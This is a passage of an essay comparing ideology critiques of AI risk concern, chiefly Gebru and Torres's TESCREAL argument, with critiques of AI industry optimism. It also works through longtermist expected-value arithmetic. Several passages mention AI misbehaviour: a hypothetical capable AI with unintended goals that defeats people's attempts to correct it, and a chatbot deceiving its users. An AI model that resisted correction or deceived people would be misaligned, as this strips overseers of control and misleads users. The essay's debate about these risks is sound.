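# Ideology Critiques of AI Risk Concern and of AI Industry Optimism Compared

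## What an ideology critique has to show

An ideology critique is an argument that people hold a set of beliefs because of where the beliefs came from or whose interests they serve, and that this makes the beliefs suspect. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels developed this kind of argument in the 1840s against the German philosophers of their day, and later critics have used it against religion, market economics and racial hierarchy. Debates about artificial intelligence now include two ideology critiques, one of the people who fear advanced AI and one of the people who build, sell and invest in it.

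AI risk concern is the view that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity and that preventing this deserves priority. The basic argument is that a system more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, could defeat their attempts to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, has made such arguments since the early 2000s, and the Rationalist community grew up around his writings and the LessWrong forum. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, later took up the cause. Others came to it from computer science. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, joined several hundred researchers and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority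 alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the concern to an ideology they call TESCREAL. Its strands include transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics).

AI industry optimism is the view, voiced by many AI executives and investors, that fast AI development will greatly benefit people in general. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen described deaths that faster AI development would have prevented as a form of murder. In 2024 essays, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted shared prosperity on a scale that is hard to imagine today, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five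 to ten. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, want technology, above all AI, developed as fast as possible. Critics of this outlook often start from the work of Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, who in 1995 named Silicon Valley's mix of counterculture and free-market belief the "Californian Ideology."

Some industry optimists also worry about AI risk. Altman and Amodei, for example, both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so a critic cannot infer a person's beliefs from the side they seem to be on.

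### Neutral and critical senses of "ideology"

Antoine Destutt de Tracy usually gets credit for coining "ideology" in the 1790s as the name for a science of ideas. Napoleon soon made it a term of abuse. Buchanan and Levinson (2024), in *Theories of Ideology*, distinguish scholars' descriptive use of the word, in which ideologies help explain how people think and act politically, from their pejorative use, in which ideologies support unjust social orders.

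The philosopher Raymond Geuss gives the fullest account of these uses in a 1981 discussion, which Eagleton (1994) reprinted in the anthology *Ideology*. In Geuss's widest descriptive sense, every human group has an ideology, since every group has some beliefs and attitudes. In a narrower sense, a group's ideology is its "world-view", which consists of beliefs that many members share, that are systematically connected, that members will not easily give up, that widely influence their conduct, and that concern central matters of life such as death and work. All of these properties come in degrees, and Geuss offers no rule for weighing them, so two fair-minded people can disagree about whether a set of Silicon Valley opinions is a world-view.

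Saying that a group has an ideology can be a neutral description or a criticism. The critical sense implies that the group is under some kind of delusion, and Geuss identifies three grounds on which a critic might claim this.

One ground for calling beliefs ideological is that their content is unsound. Geuss lists typical errors: presenting a value judgement as a fact, mistaking a social arrangement for a natural one, mistaking one group's interest for everyone's, and failing to notice that a belief is self-fulfilling. A critic who hears an executive say that nobody can stop AI will suspect the executive of presenting a business decision as a law of nature.

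Beliefs can also be criticized as ideological because of their function, if they help to support domination. Geuss distinguishes beliefs that justify a ruling group's position from those that merely keep it stable. For example, people who think their rulers are too ruthless to resist will stay quiet, which helps the rulers, even if they don't think the rulers have any right to rule.

The remaining ground for critique is a belief's suspect origin. In William Clare Roberts's version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025), a person believes something only because of certain social facts, those facts are no reason to believe it, and learning of them would undermine the belief. This standard is demanding because it requires that the person have no other basis for the belief.

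In a passage quoted in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013), Geuss explains that ideology critique faults a form of consciousness "for being false, for being a form of delusion", not for being nasty or immoral. Roberts records that other theorists do count complicity in injustice as a fault in its own right. But on Geuss's account, a critic who shows that a movement's founder held repugnant opinions must still connect those opinions to an error in what the movement's members now believe before the argument counts as ideology critique.

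### Five claims and the evidence for each

Geuss's grounds apply only if there is a set of beliefs to criticise and somebody holds it. In the arguments about AI, people dispute both points, so a full ideology critique has to establish them as well, which makes five claims in all.

The coherence claim is that the grouped beliefs form one system. Evidence for it includes texts in which the same writers argue from one of the beliefs to another, and logical links, where accepting one belief gives a person reason to accept the next. Overlapping membership is much weaker evidence, because members of a group can share unrelated beliefs, as when most of a choir votes for the same party. Links can also run in only one direction. Longtermism gives its adherents a strong reason to worry about extinction, but people who have never heard of longtermism can worry about extinction too.

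The attribution claim is that the people named hold the beliefs attributed to them. The best evidence is surveys for a group and a person's own considered statements for an individual. Critics often rely on weaker evidence, such as a conference someone attended, a donor someone accepted money from, or a forum someone once posted on. These facts are worth collecting because they show contact with an idea, which makes belief more likely, but they cannot replace asking people what they believe.

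The lineage claim is that the beliefs descend from an earlier, discredited tradition. To establish this, the critic needs a record of who read, taught, cited or recruited whom. Resemblance is not enough, because people can arrive at similar ideas independently. The record must also cover the part of the tradition that discredited it, since a later field can inherit other parts. Chemists, for example, inherited equipment and techniques from alchemists but did not keep the belief in the philosopher's stone.

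The influence claim is that the beliefs cause conduct or serve someone's power. It needs a mechanism, for reasons given below, and a prediction that would be different if something else were the cause. If a company that believes in AI's benefits behaves exactly as a company that wants money would, its behaviour doesn't show whether the belief had any effect.

The last claim, the warrant claim, is that the beliefs are false or that people hold them without good reason. Only direct argument about the subject matter can fully support it. For AI risk concern, that means arguing about what advanced systems could do and whether people could control them, and for AI industry optimism, it means arguing about growth, medicine and who would share in the gains.

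A dispute over rent control shows how some of the five can hold without the others. Suppose a tenants' organiser says that a city's landlords are in the grip of a "property ideology". The landlords believe that rent control shrinks the supply of housing, that evictions should be easier and that property taxes are too high. The organiser says that they inherited these beliefs from the men who once kept black families out of the suburbs, that the beliefs drive their lobbying, and that the beliefs are false.

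The landlords' association has a handbook that derives all three positions from a single premise, that owners build and repair only when it pays, so the coherence claim is well supported. In a survey, nine in ten members opposed rent control but only a third favoured easier evictions, so the attribution claim holds for one belief but fails for the package. The lineage claim fails because the organiser can't point to any book, teacher or founder that connects the members to the segregationists.

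Influence is harder to settle, because landlords who cared only about income would also lobby against rent control. The organiser has to find a case where landlords would act differently depending on whether belief or income motivated them. One such case is owners of new buildings that the city has exempted from rent control. Controls on older buildings cost these owners nothing and may even bring them tenants. If they lobby against the controls anyway, money alone probably does not explain it, unless they fear that the city will end the exemption. As for warrant, the landlords' central belief that rent control reduces the supply of rental housing serves their interests, but most economists share it and there is good evidence for it.

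### Why "it serves the powerful" needs a mechanism

A critic who says that a belief serves the powerful has only described an effect of the belief. Rain benefits umbrella makers, for example, but that doesn't explain why it rains. To explain why people hold the belief, the critic has to show that its effect somehow helps to produce or preserve it. Philosophers call this a functional explanation, meaning one in which something exists because of what it does.

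In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the political theorist Jon Elster complained that Marxists had stopped distinguishing between an institution that serves capitalism and one that survives because it does. They wrote as though every institution in capitalist society did both, and they protected this assumption by adjusting the period over which the benefit was supposed to appear. An explanation that its supporters can adjust in this way will fit any outcome, so the influence claim needs a prediction that could fail.

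Elster set out the alternatives in a later essay, which Eagleton also reprinted. A person's place in society may produce a belief through an ordinary error of reasoning. Their wishes may produce it, as when someone who wants a promotion comes to expect one. Or the belief may exist because of the benefit it brings. Only the last of these is a functional explanation, and Elster saw no reason to expect the other two kinds of belief to benefit anyone in particular. His example is a manufacturer who predicts that a general tax rise will push up prices across the economy, because inside one firm a tax looks like any other cost. The manufacturer's position has shaped the belief, but a government that acted on it would hurt manufacturers. Elster added that even a systematic correlation between the illusions of the oppressed and the interests of their rulers would not show that the interests explain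 the illusions.

The political philosopher Michael Rosen writes in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology* that, in the classic theory of ideology, false beliefs sustain a social order and exist because they sustain it. Biologists similarly explain giraffes' long necks by the food that long necks let them reach. That explanation works in biology because giraffes with longer necks ate better and left more offspring. Rosen finds no comparable mechanism in societies. Marxists instead tend to argue that, since capitalism is oppressive and workers accept it, workers must be deluded and capitalism must have produced the delusion. Both inferences are doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry similarly objects that often the only evidence that the oppressed believe in their oppression is that they do not revolt, which is the fact the theorist wanted to explain.

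People may have a simpler reason not to revolt. Rosen imagines a group of hostages and a lone gunman. The hostages all know that together they could overpower him, but whoever moves first will probably die. They obey him without believing he has any right to command them. The philosopher Joseph Heath argued in 2000 that much of what critics call ideology has this structure. People who behave sensibly as individuals can produce a result that all of them dislike, and a critic should rule this out before concluding that they are irrational. Heath's caution applies to AI companies. Executives who privately fear the technology might all prefer a slower pace and still race, because a company that slows down alone only lets a competitor take the lead. To an outsider, their conduct would fit AI industry optimism perfectly, even though they are not optimistic.

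Rosen finds it unsurprising that people who gain from an arrangement come to think well of it, but is puzzled that those who lose by it do too. Roberts adds that we should expect powerful people in particular to be mistaken, because their subordinates tell them what they want to hear. So the critique of AI risk concern has more to explain than the critique of industry optimism. It is easy to understand why someone who owns shares in an AI company expects AI to be good for the world, though a critic would still have to explain why people without shares agree. A critic who says that fear of AI serves the powerful has to explain why many of those who voice the fear want governments to restrain the companies that supposedly profit from it.

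Defenders of ideology critique answer that Elster and Rosen have looked for the mechanism in the wrong place. Sally Haslanger (2017), in *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, holds that an ideology includes beliefs but consists mainly of shared cultural tools, such as concepts, scripts and habits of attention, which guide people into unjust practices. The mechanism is a loop in which officials put good schools in white suburbs and toxic waste in poor black neighbourhoods, residents form ideas about who deserves what from what they see, and those ideas guide later decisions about where things go. Haslanger compares this to a heating system, where the thermostat setting is a true but incomplete explanation of a room's steady temperature because it leaves out the boiler.

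This answer has substance because a researcher could check each link in the loop. It also changes what the critic has to prove. Haslanger's account allows people to take part in the same practice with quite different beliefs, so the influence claim can succeed even where the attribution claim fails. An engineer may help build advanced AI at great speed, in an industry with inherited habits and vocabulary, without having any opinion about humanity's future. But a critique of the practice then gives little evidence about whether any particular person's stated belief is false.

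Other defenders accept the demand for a mechanism in a form closer to Elster's. Bianchin counts beliefs as ideological if they function to support existing social practices, if a systematically distorted process produced them, and if those practices themselves triggered the distortion. Some philosophers reject the demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* describes holists who think "the depression caused the war" can be a complete explanation without an underlying account of individuals. That may be right about depressions and wars, where historians have many cases to compare. But the AI critiques concern a few thousand people over some thirty years, and in so small a case a critic who offers no mechanism has very little else to support the critique.

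### Origins and justification

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of inferring that a belief is false from how it arose. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure, and chemists believe this because of later experiments.

The origins of a belief can still matter. Rosen defends a limited use of them. When neither logic nor evidence settles a question, the reasons people are drawn to an answer are relevant to how far anyone should trust it. Someone who believes something only because it is cheering should distrust the belief. Forecasts about advanced AI fit Rosen's condition fairly well, because the evidence for them is indirect and experts disagree. This gives grounds for examining both optimism and pessimism about AI. Optimism is cheering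 and, for some people, lucrative, while pessimism can be flattering to those who think that they alone have seen the danger.

A belief's origins can also be evidence of how well it is supported. In *Political Genealogies for Conspiracy Theories, Debunked*, Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2025) uses the term "epistemic genealogy" for a history of a belief that bears on whether the belief is justified. Such a history can count for or against the belief. The discovery that antisemites fabricated the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* destroys whatever support the text seemed to give to the idea of a Jewish plot for world domination. Learning how reporters established the theory that President Nixon's circle conspired to cover up the Watergate burglary gives us more reason to believe it. A "political genealogy", a term that Stamatiadis-Bréhier takes from the philosopher Nader Shoaibi, instead explains which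 social and political conditions allowed a belief to spread, and it may not address whether the belief is justified.

Critics of AI ideologies often trace the political origins of a belief and then draw a conclusion about whether it is justified. Suppose that AI risk concern spread because a few wealthy donors paid for institutes, fellowships and conferences. That would explain why many more people hold it now than in 2005. But donors have also paid for malaria research, and that doesn't make the biology of malaria any less well supported. To reach a conclusion about justification, the critic would need a debunking argument, which claims that whatever produced the belief would have produced it whether or not it was true.

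Stamatiadis-Bréhier adds the complication that a theory and one person's belief in it can have different histories. For example, the fossil fuel industry may have manufactured a theory that someone accepts because of a dream. Similarly, a machine learning researcher might come to fear AI after watching systems improve faster than expected, and only later discover that transhumanists had feared it first. The idea's transhumanist history would then have played no part in the researcher's reasons for fearing AI.

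### Turning the analysis on the analyst

In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), the sociologist Karl Mannheim pointed out that Marxists traced their opponents' ideas to class position but treated their own as simply correct. He thought a consistent analyst had to examine every position this way, including the analyst's own. Once people do this, he argued, the study of ideology stops being one party's weapon and becomes a general sociology of knowledge.

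If social position shapes all thought, it shapes the critic's thought too, and Buchanan and Levinson discuss the worry that ideological bias will then distort any evaluation of an ideology. Rosen sensibly replies that people regularly judge their own past views to be wrong without standing outside all human interests. A critic doesn't need a privileged position to say that others are mistaken, but does owe them an argument. For the two AI critiques, this means that the critic's university, employer, political allies and rivalries are fair subjects of inquiry, on the same terms as Yudkowsky's mailing lists or Andreessen's portfolio.

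In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, turned Mannheim's consistency into a rule that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Before Bloor, historians of science had tended to explain a discarded theory by the politics or religion of its supporters and a successful theory by the fact that it was right. Bloor objected that scientists who turn out to be right also have teachers, patrons and ambitions.

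Philosophers have objected to Bloor's rule because evidence sometimes explains belief. The reporters on Watergate came to believe in a cover-up largely because they found signs of one, and an explanation that left this out would be worse. Bloor's rule allows this kind of explanation, since gathering evidence can also shape the beliefs of people who end up wrong. It forbids deciding first who is right and then explaining one side's beliefs by evidence and the other's by psychology. A critic who explains Yudkowsky's fears by his social circle in the 1990s has to be willing to explain Andreessen's lack of fear, and the critic's own, in the same way.

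## AI risk concern as part of a transhumanist and longtermist ideology

Émile Torres once belonged to the movement they now criticise. They worked for years on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, and in 2017 they published a book that defended the general idea of longtermism. At a July 2023 Truthdig event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gave three reasons for leaving. First, they began to read scholars who were not white men, and the longtermist picture of the future came to look narrow. Second, they studied population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks how to value lives that may never begin, and found the arguments for longtermism weaker than they had hoped. Third, they read about utopian movements that turned violent and noticed that many combined a vision of a perfect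 future with a belief that the end justifies the means. The reason about population ethics bears most directly on whether longtermism is true, while the one about violence is a reason to fear longtermism whether or not it is true.

### From longtermism to TESCREAL

Torres made the case in two magazine essays in 2021. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs, opens with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, that climate change would not be an existential risk unless it led to runaway warming, as probably happened on Venus. Torres considers the cynical explanation that Tallinn, worth some $900 million, can expect to escape the worst of a hotter climate, but thinks the remark reflects longtermism instead.

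Torres accepts long-term thinking, such as storing nuclear waste carefully to protect people not yet born, but objects to the idea that what matters most is for intelligent life from Earth to fulfil its "potential" in the universe. This idea comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and later founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. As Torres reads Bostrom, humanity's potential includes replacing itself with a "posthuman" species, settling space and running enormous numbers of happy minds on computers.

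By that standard, disasters from which humanity recovers hardly matter. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of the worst catastrophes in history, including the two world wars, as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres also quotes a 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, who found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and so shape the future more. Torres concludes that longtermism appeals to wealthy people because it excuses them from worrying much about poverty or moderate warming and lets them see themselves as better people for attending to something grander.

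A few months later, Torres's Aeon essay *Against longtermism* called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Other philosophers also criticized it. Alice Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) traced it to effective altruism, which had first focused on poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms.

The critics' target grew beyond a moral theory when Torres began working with Timnit Gebru, who says that Google fired her for raising concerns about large language models. Gebru wanted to write about how eugenics had influenced the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. The two recalled at the Truthdig event that they kept having to stop and explain who belonged to which movement. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist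 who had participated in the Extropian movement, had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped found longtermism. Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL to avoid repeating the list of movements.

Torres introduced the acronym to a wider public in 2023, in a Twitter thread and then in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The article gives two definitions of a "TESCREAList": a person who endorses most or all of the ideologies, or anyone "linked to" more than one of them. The difference matters a great deal for the attribution claim, because a donation or a conference appearance could satisfy the looser definition but not the stricter one. Some readers, including Brennan in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubt that the label is informative at all.

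Gebru and Torres's full paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, came out in the journal First Monday in April 2024. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, describes a single movement, dating from the early 1990s, which holds that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible, while keeping it under its builders' control, because utopia is probably impossible without it. That description fits some of the people who fund AI companies, but not Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop them.

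### What the TESCREAL paper argues

Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they drew on writings by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on projects and on the money that connects organisations, and scholarship on the history of eugenics, transhumanism and other social phenomena. These sources are suitable for tracing what prominent people wrote and funded, but they cannot show what most people who work on AI believe.

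Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online companion to the paper, collects several quite different definitions of AGI. In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, described a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. When well-funded organisations pursue a goal that they define so differently, it is reasonable to ask what attracts them to it.

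Gebru and Torres's answer is a group of seven ideologies, which Torres arranged in roughly the order in which they appeared:

- Transhumanism takes its name from a word that the biologist Julian Huxley popularised in 1957.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. It began with the Extropy Institute in 1988 and combined faith in limitless growth with faith in free markets.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that self-improving AI will bring about a "Singularity", after which change will be too fast for humans to comprehend.
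- Cosmism, in the modern form that Goertzel set out in 2010, looks forward to humans merging with machines, spreading through space and re-engineering the universe.
- Rationalism is the project of training people to reason better, which Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong has promoted since 2009.
- Effective altruism became an organised movement in 2011, when supporters founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford.
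- Longtermism, the newest of the seven, got its name in 2017.

Gebru and Torres say that these ideologies share four properties. First, all seven have common roots through their connection to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and some people belong to several of their communities. Second, they have an eschatology, a doctrine about humanity's ultimate fate, in which AGI leads either to paradise or to extinction. Torres says that AI's most eager promoters and its most frightened critics both hold this doctrine. Third, discriminatory attitudes are widespread among their adherents. Fourth, they are very influential because billionaires such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Tallinn have funded the organisations that spread them.

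The evidence on attitudes includes a 1990s email in which Bostrom told the Extropian mailing list that black people are less intelligent than white people. He later apologised for using a racial slur in the email but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim. The evidence also includes a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested on members of the movement. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that it deducted points for an IQ below 120 and gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, describes such attitudes as a legacy of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They may well make someone unwilling to join these communities, but Geuss's account requires a critic to connect them to an error in the reasons people give for fearing AI.

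The critique is most persuasive about the years when few researchers took AGI seriously. In 2007 Goertzel and Pennachin edited the first book on AGI, a name the researcher Shane Legg had suggested, and Goertzel openly hoped for a "transhuman AGI". Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's research group, then called the Singularity Institute. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with early money from Thiel, Musk and Tallinn, and Globaia records that another founder, Demis Hassabis, secured Thiel's investment after that year's Singularity Summit. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged $1 billion to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known effective altruist in business.

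Torres acknowledges in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google want profits, and claims only that the ideology is an equally important part of the explanation. This is plausible for the early years. Investors often back companies long before they make money, but someone first had to think AGI was worth building, and the people who did had been discussing posthuman futures with one another since the 1990s.

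The same history helps explain where fear of AGI came from. Yudkowsky looked forward to the Singularity before he grew anxious about it in the early 2000s, so in his case the fear began as a worry about a plan he supported. Gebru and Torres would predict this, but one would also expect it if the danger were real, because the people who think hardest about a technology are often the first to see how it could go wrong. Leo Szilard, who patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, was among the first to fear an atomic bomb.

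Gebru and Torres go on to allege four harms:

- Companies build unscoped systems, meaning systems with no defined purpose. An engineer can test a brake against the job it has to do, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that should do everything. Meta advertised its Galactica system in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.
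- The race uses up resources, including energy, data and investors' attention. The technology chief of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the large companies' models perform poorly in those languages.
- Companies evade accountability by describing their products as if they were people, which draws attention away from the people responsible. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's filters.
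- Companies co-opt the word "safety". A firm that claims to be protecting humanity from AGI can call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products.

Most of these complaints are about building AGI. People who fear AGI share at least one of them. Yudkowsky, for example, also opposes building it because nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Low pay and wasted energy would be just as bad if companies pursued AGI purely for money. The charge about "safety" is serious, and it is the only one aimed at AI risk concern itself. At the Truthdig event, Gebru recalled that Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and soon afterwards announced his own AI company.

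In a passage that Jaiswal quotes, Gebru and Torres write that these ideologies drive the race "even though not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes" to them. They also accept that some people who work on AGI may not realise how close they are to these communities.

Gebru went further at the event and said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had not belonged to the bundle. She linked Hinton's alarm to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Bengio's to a conversation with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter calling for a pause. Torres remembered that longtermists had struggled for years to interest scientists like these in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. So the scientists did get the idea from longtermists, at least in part. But people pass on good arguments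 in conversation as well as dogmas, and we can't tell which Bengio heard from Tegmark just by knowing that they talked.

### The arithmetic of future lives

Longtermists often compare actions by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 people has an expected value of ten lives. Doctors and insurers routinely reason this way, but the method causes problems when one of the numbers is extremely large.

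The passage that Torres attacks most often comes from a paper Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom estimated that a civilisation that spread through space and ran minds on computers could support at least 10⁵² human lives of ordinary length, a 1 followed by 52 zeros. He then supposed that this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives. Finally he considered an action that cuts the risk of losing this future by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. As a probability, that is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The value of the action is therefore:

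10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

By this calculation, an imperceptibly small reduction in the risk is worth about 125 billion billion times as much as saving all of the roughly 8 billion people alive today.

Bostrom states the result as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is ten billion times smaller than his inputs imply. The error doesn't affect his argument, because 10²⁰ lives is still over 12 billion times the present population. But this is a reason for suspicion, because the evidence for the individual numbers hardly constrains the conclusion if it holds despite an error of a factor of ten billion.

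The longtermist argument for reducing extinction risk does not depend on space travel or digital minds. If ten billion people were born every century for the next million years, 10¹⁴ people would live on an Earth much like ours. Torres reports in Current Affairs that the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used that number in a 2021 paper to calculate that cutting the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would be as valuable as saving a million lives. A person could accept this reasoning while rejecting transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, which counts against the claim that the seven ideologies form one system.

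Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons, one that saves a million living people and another that slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ people will come to exist. Torres says the philosophers would have to flip a coin, since the two options have the same expected value.

Most people would save the million, and there are respectable reasons to. Choosing the coin toss means assuming that bringing a new person into existence is as good as saving one who already exists. Many philosophers reject that assumption, because someone who never exists does not suffer a loss. The argument is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can tell whether a given research grant has lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ or raised it by the same amount. If the grant raised the risk, it would be a catastrophe by the same arithmetic.

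Torres also reports an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that shows how much these calculations rely on guesswork. They estimated that, if 10²⁴ more people could exist in the future, every $100 spent on making superintelligence safe would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. This assumes that $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion (a trillion divided by 10²⁴), so $1 billion would lower it by 0.001 of a percentage point. That guess may be sensible, but nobody has measured the effect.

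### Counting only people alive today

Even if future people count for nothing, a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. That is roughly as many as died in the Second World War, and more than a century of malaria deaths at the present rate of about 600,000 a year. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million lives in expectation. The Rationalist blogger Scott Alexander similarly argued in 2022 that people don't need longtermism to worry about extinction, since they and everyone they know would die.

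This reply works only if the probabilities are fairly large, as the following comparison shows.

| Lives that count | Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵² future lives, with a 1% chance that the estimate is right | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 10¹⁴ future lives | One millionth of a percentage point | 1 million |
| 8 billion present lives | One tenth of a percentage point | 8 million |
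| 8 billion present lives | One millionth of a percentage point | 80 |
| 8 billion present lives | 10⁻²⁰ | Practically none |

Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone has ample reason for concern even if they count only people now alive. If they put the chance at one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths, and they would need to count future generations to justify treating AI as a priority. The reply therefore shifts the argument to how large the risk is. The 1% figure is only an illustration, but some estimates are much higher. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten, though that includes some disasters short of extinction.

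The reply also doesn't show that AI should come before every other cause. At the rate that Greaves and MacAskill assumed, $1 billion would save 80,000 living people in expectation, or one for every $12,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for about $5,000, so the same money would save around 200,000 people. On these figures, work on AI safety is a respectable cause but not the best one. If safety research were ten times as effective as they assumed, the ranking would reverse. Either way, the two estimates are close enough that evidence could change the ranking, whereas a figure of a trillion lives for $100 would put AI safety first before anyone had looked at the evidence.

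Torres is therefore right that longtermism greatly changes how its adherents rank causes. It also changes how they judge disasters that leave survivors. A catastrophe that kills half of humanity is half as bad as extinction if only present lives count, but it is a trivial loss if 10⁵² future lives count too and the survivors rebuild. Bostrom has called such a disaster "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". People who worry about AI for the sake of the living have no reason to describe wars, pandemics or climate change this way.

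Some positions that Torres traces to longtermism can be explained without it. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by air strike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres attributed this position to longtermism in Truthdig. But Yudkowsky also thinks that AGI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. A person who believes that, and cares only about people alive today, should prefer a 10% chance of a war that kills half of humanity (400 million expected deaths) to the near-certain deaths of all 8 billion. That person's probabilities may be badly wrong, but the argument does not depend on valuing future digital people.

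Another of Yudkowsky's statements is harder to explain this way. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough should survive to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". If only people alive today mattered, a policy that left only a few thousand of them alive would have almost no point. His answer makes sense only if the far future matters enormously, so Torres's charge is justified here.

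The argument that AI endangers people now alive also limits how far critics can discredit concern about AI risk by pointing to its origins. On Roberts's definition, a belief has a suspect origin only if the believer has no other basis for it, and the danger to people now alive is another possible basis. Gebru and Torres could answer that supporters of this argument reached their belief by counting potential future lives, and cite the danger to living people because it is a more respectable public justification. That may be true of people who were longtermists before they worried about AI, but it is unlikely to be true of those who had never heard of longtermism. The critics would need to know how many people are in each group.

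### Worldview and argument

In September 2025 the journalist Sigal Samuel responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, in a Vox article titled "'AI will kill everyone' is not an argument. It's a worldview." Samuel compared their outlook with that of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who think of AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually, as electricity did. She treated both outlooks as worldviews that shape how people interpret the evidence. When a chatbot deceives its users, for example, a follower of Yudkowsky may see an early sign of catastrophe, while a follower of Narayanan and Kapoor may see a fault that engineers can fix.

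Samuel's approach doesn't depend on a historical link between transhumanism and eugenics. It applies equally to sceptics and believers in AI risk, as Mannheim thought a consistent analysis should. It also helps explain why well-informed people can look at the same systems for years and still disagree.

The ideology critique has more difficulty explaining people who change their minds. On Geuss's account, people do not easily give up a worldview, yet Bengio became alarmed about AI within a few months in 2023, after decades of building neural networks without much fear of them. A belief that belongs to a worldview can also rest on an argument. Yudkowsky and Soares's case is a version of the basic argument that people could not correct a more capable system with unintended goals. A reader can reject one of its premises and keep the others. Narayanan and Kapoor do something like this when they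 argue that AI will spread slowly enough for people to stay in control.

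## AI industry optimism as a political ideology

The critique of AI industry optimism goes back to a 1995 essay about the early internet, in which Barbrook and Cameron argued that a political doctrine was spreading from Silicon Valley along with its products. According to this doctrine, new technology would make everyone free and prosperous as long as governments kept out of the way. Many investors now say much the same about AI.

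### The Californian Ideology

Barbrook and Cameron, in *The Californian Ideology*, traced the doctrine to two once-opposed traditions. The hippies and the New Left of the San Francisco Bay Area campaigned against war, racism and pollution, while the New Right wanted free markets and a smaller state. In May 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, sent armed police against protesters who had occupied People's Park in Berkeley. One man died and 128 others needed hospital treatment. Less than thirty years later, many people in California's technology industry held beliefs from both traditions.

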